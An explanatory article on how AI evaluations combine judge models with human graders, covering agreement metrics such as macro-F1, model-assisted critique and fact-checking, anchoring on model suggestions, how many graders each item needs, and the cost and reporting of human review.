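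HealthBench and its successors measure agreement between the judge and physicians with macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for the criteria that a reply meets and one for those it doesn't. Suppose a physician decides that replies met 70 of 100 criteria. A judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with the physician 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.41. A judge that wrongly failed 12 of the 70 met criteria and wrongly passed 12 of the 30 unmet ones would agree 76% of the time and score 0.71.

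HealthBench's grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, does about as well as the second of these. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI summaries in Google's search results, compared its grades with 6,200 physician grades and got a macro-F1 of 0.707, close to the 0.709 OpenAI had reported. A perfect score was impossible because the comparison counted every physician's grade separately, so whenever two physicians disagreed about a criterion, the grader had to disagree with one of them.

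A macro-F1 of 0.71 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well physicians agree with each other. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a later medical test, uses 50 cases to measure agreement between two physicians and between physicians and the judge. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which tests Chinese medical models, also follows HealthBench's procedure. The typical faults it lists in low-scoring replies include omitting the warning signs that should send a patient to emergency care.

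The agreement figure of 0.71 also covers only the 34 general criteria that physicians used to grade replies, each of which applies to many conversations. But when *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench's criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's summaries, 85% of the 41,180 criteria were specific to one conversation. The judge may apply those just as well, or better if they are more concrete, but the agreement figure doesn't measure this.

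A list of criteria can have the same gap as an answer key. If the adviser leaves the deadline off the list, the judge model will not check for it. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer, discusses almost the same case in an opinion column for the Hindustan Times, where a public-service chatbot omits an application deadline. She recommends adding the missing criterion and then rechecking the answers that people have already graded. A judge model makes this rechecking practical.

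### A model writes the critique and a person checks it

Experts can't list in advance everything that might be wrong with a long program. OpenAI tried using a model to point out possible faults for people to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques of ChatGPT's code.

To get code with known faults, CriticGPT's developers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe them. The contractors had to check that an existing critic model missed each bug at least once in three attempts. CriticGPT then found many more of the bugs than other contractors did when they reviewed the code without help. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. On code where ChatGPT had made the mistakes, contractors who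 didn't know who or what had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques contained more real bugs but also more invented ones, so the researchers could adjust the balance between the two but not eliminate the invented bugs. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques found about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer invented ones. They often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own, which suggests that they contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

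CriticGPT is now two years old, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. A newer paper, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), tests a similar division of work on fact-checking, a task that matters for any fluent model. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, had people and an AI fact-checker verify 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and took its most common verdict. They measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed with that verdict.

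| Who decided | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Individual raters, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority of raters | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with raters deciding the cases where it was unsure | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters shown the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

Dividing the work between raters and the AI helped because the raters, though worse than the AI overall, did better on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. The AI got 60.5% of those sentences right, while a majority vote of the raters got 71.3%.

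The kind of help also mattered. Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence. When they saw only search results and quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong.

The gains may be somewhat overstated, because Jain and colleagues tried ten forms of assistance and chose the low-confidence cutoff using the same sentences they report results on. As raters gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate. A company using such a system would need to retest it as its raters improve.

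### When people see the model's verdict first

Many companies and researchers use people more simply, asking them to review labels a model has suggested. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how this affects the labels. They recruited 410 crowd workers to label extracts from recorded community discussions. The main set had 200 extracts from New York discussions about health and vaccination during the pandemic, and 20 possible labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each extract, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

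Without help, the workers' majority vote included only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. Among workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions, it included 81 to 87%, depending on how the page presented them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this. The suggestions saved no time, but they made the workers more confident.

The change was large enough to alter a study's findings. People working alone applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 extracts. With suggestions they applied it to 19, which made it one of the more common reasons for decisions about vaccination.

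Showing people GPT-4's suggestions also made GPT-4 look far better. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although GPT-4's own labels were the same. People also agreed with each other more. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, so a researcher who checked only for consistency would have found the assisted labels more trustworthy.

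The task was subjective, so some of the suggestions may have been improvements. The workers kept passing simple comprehension checks at about the same rate, which suggests they were still reading. But even good suggestions can't provide an independent check on the model that made them.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, would also make the correction of a judge's estimate less accurate. Suppose the people who graded the 500 answers had seen the judge's verdicts and accepted half of the ones they would otherwise have rejected. They would have marked about 9% of the sample unsafe instead of 11%, and the corrected estimate would have been 10% instead of 12%. The judge would have seemed more accurate, so the margin would have shrunk from 2.2 to about 1.6 points even though the estimate was further from the truth.

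People who grade such a sample should therefore work without seeing the judge's verdicts. In other designs, a model's help is safer when people can check it. A contractor can run the code to see whether a reported bug is real, and a rater can read a quotation, but there is no similar way to check a suggested label for an ambiguous remark. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to make their own decision first.

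### More graders or more answers

People disagree even when they work independently, and a research team with a fixed budget has to choose between paying one person to grade each of 1,000 answers and paying 20 people to grade each of 50. Most researchers use one to five people per item, which is often too few, according to Korn and Welty's *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026).

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) bases its advice on simulations at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology. The researchers used five real collections of ratings to generate many artificial ones with similar patterns of disagreement. In each, one simulated model gave answers that matched people's, and a second gave noisier answers. The researchers then looked for the fewest human ratings needed to tell reliably which model was better, and for the best way to divide those ratings.

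How closely a model's verdicts match people's depends on the measure of agreement. One test checks whether the model's verdict matches the majority of graders. Another, total variation, compares the full range of opinion by adding up, for each item, the differences between the share of people who chose each label and the share the model gave it. If 60% of people call an answer unsafe and 40% call it safe, while the model's verdicts are 90% unsafe and 10% safe, the total variation is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A majority test would find no difference because the majority verdict is unsafe in both cases.

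| Ratings that the simulation imitated | Majority verdict: ratings needed | Graders per item | Range of opinion: ratings needed | Graders per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments on social media | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text, rated in 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
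| Tweets about jobs, changes of job | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Korn and Welty's conclusion that researchers often need more than ten graders per item applies mainly to tests that measure the range of opinion. For finding the majority verdict, one or two graders per item worked best in four of the five cases. If 60% of all possible graders would call an answer unsafe, a single grader matches the majority 60% of the time, and a vote among five matches it 68% of the time. Using five graders costs five times as much for a gain of only eight percentage points, and the money might be better spent on grading four more answers.

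Other work on fixed budgets is divided in the same way. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable when people rated each document once than when they rated half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could make a comparison easier to reproduce.

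Whether a safety test needs expert graders or a larger number of graders depends on why graders disagree. If some graders overlook the missing deadline, a second opinion from an expert is more useful than 20 from people who don't know the rules. If clinicians differ over how much danger a message shows, only a larger number of graders can show how common each view is.

Using many graders per item also means that a fixed number of ratings covers fewer items. In the simulation based on chatbot safety, 500 ratings with 80 people per item cover only about six conversations. That is enough in the simulation because every item comes from the same statistical pattern. In practice, if a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 100, a random sample of six conversations has only about a 6% chance of including one.

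The suggested total of about 1,000 ratings may also be too low. Pandita and colleagues did not test their predictions on new ratings, which they say their lab could not afford to collect. Their simulation also did not track individual graders across items, although some people are consistently stricter than others. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for this and found that researchers needed more ratings in total. On the chatbot safety data, the best number of graders per item rose from 40 to 100 for one measure.

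A panel of judge models would be a cheaper way to collect many opinions, but the models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine leading models from seven families on pairs of sentences that 100 people had also labelled. The nine verdicts carried about as much information as two independent ones.

### Cost, speed and reporting

The cost of a human evaluation depends heavily on how people give their judgments. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues used a rate of €12 an hour to estimate the cost of comparing four models with enough participants for a statistically reliable result.

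| Method | Participants needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each text on a scale | 32 | €169 |
| Pick the best and worst of four texts | 285 | €2,179 |
| Say whether each text meets a criterion | 382 | €2,492 |
| Compare texts in pairs | 299 | €3,673 |

These are projections from a small study with eight texts. The pairwise method was expensive partly because each participant had to compare all 28 possible pairs. Three of the five people interviewed about that method found it tedious, and some had begun to skim. GPT-4 came first with all four methods, but the order of the other models varied, so a company can't assume that the cheapest method will produce the same ranking as the others.

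Human graders work slowly, which limits how much they can check even when there is enough money to pay them. Jain and colleagues' raters checked about 25 sentences an hour. At that pace, one person would need about 20 hours to grade the 500 answers in the safety example and about 400 hours to grade the other 10,000. OpenAI's contractors spent 50 minutes on each critique, and at that rate reviewing 500 programs would take more than 400 hours.

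*EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to evaluate models on business decisions, warns that adding newer models becomes harder over time because the organisers lose access to the original experts. New experts would give somewhat different scores, so the organisers might have to repeat the whole study to compare old and new models fairly.

Safety grading can also distress graders, who may spend hours reading about violence, abuse and suicide. Assigning more graders to each item exposes more people to the same material. A judge model can reduce this exposure by grading the clear cases, but the doubtful ones left for people may be just as upsetting.

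Graders who work online can also paste an item into a chatbot and submit its verdict as their own. Researchers would then have the anchoring problem without knowing it, and agreement between such graders would partly measure how consistently one model answers. Paying by the item makes the shortcut more tempting, and attention checks can't rule it out, since some models pass them more often than crowd workers do.

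Readers often can't tell how researchers dealt with any of this. Tallam's column cites an analysis of 284 papers that evaluated long texts written by models. More than half did not report whether their human graders agreed with one another, and fewer than a third explained how they settled disagreements. She recommends that anyone buying an AI system ask who graded the answers, what their qualifications were, which written rules they followed, and whether they had seen a model's suggestions first. For the New York extracts, whether graders had seen a model's suggestions accounts for the difference between F1 scores of 0.47 and 0.79, and a company could truthfully describe both scores as the result of human review.
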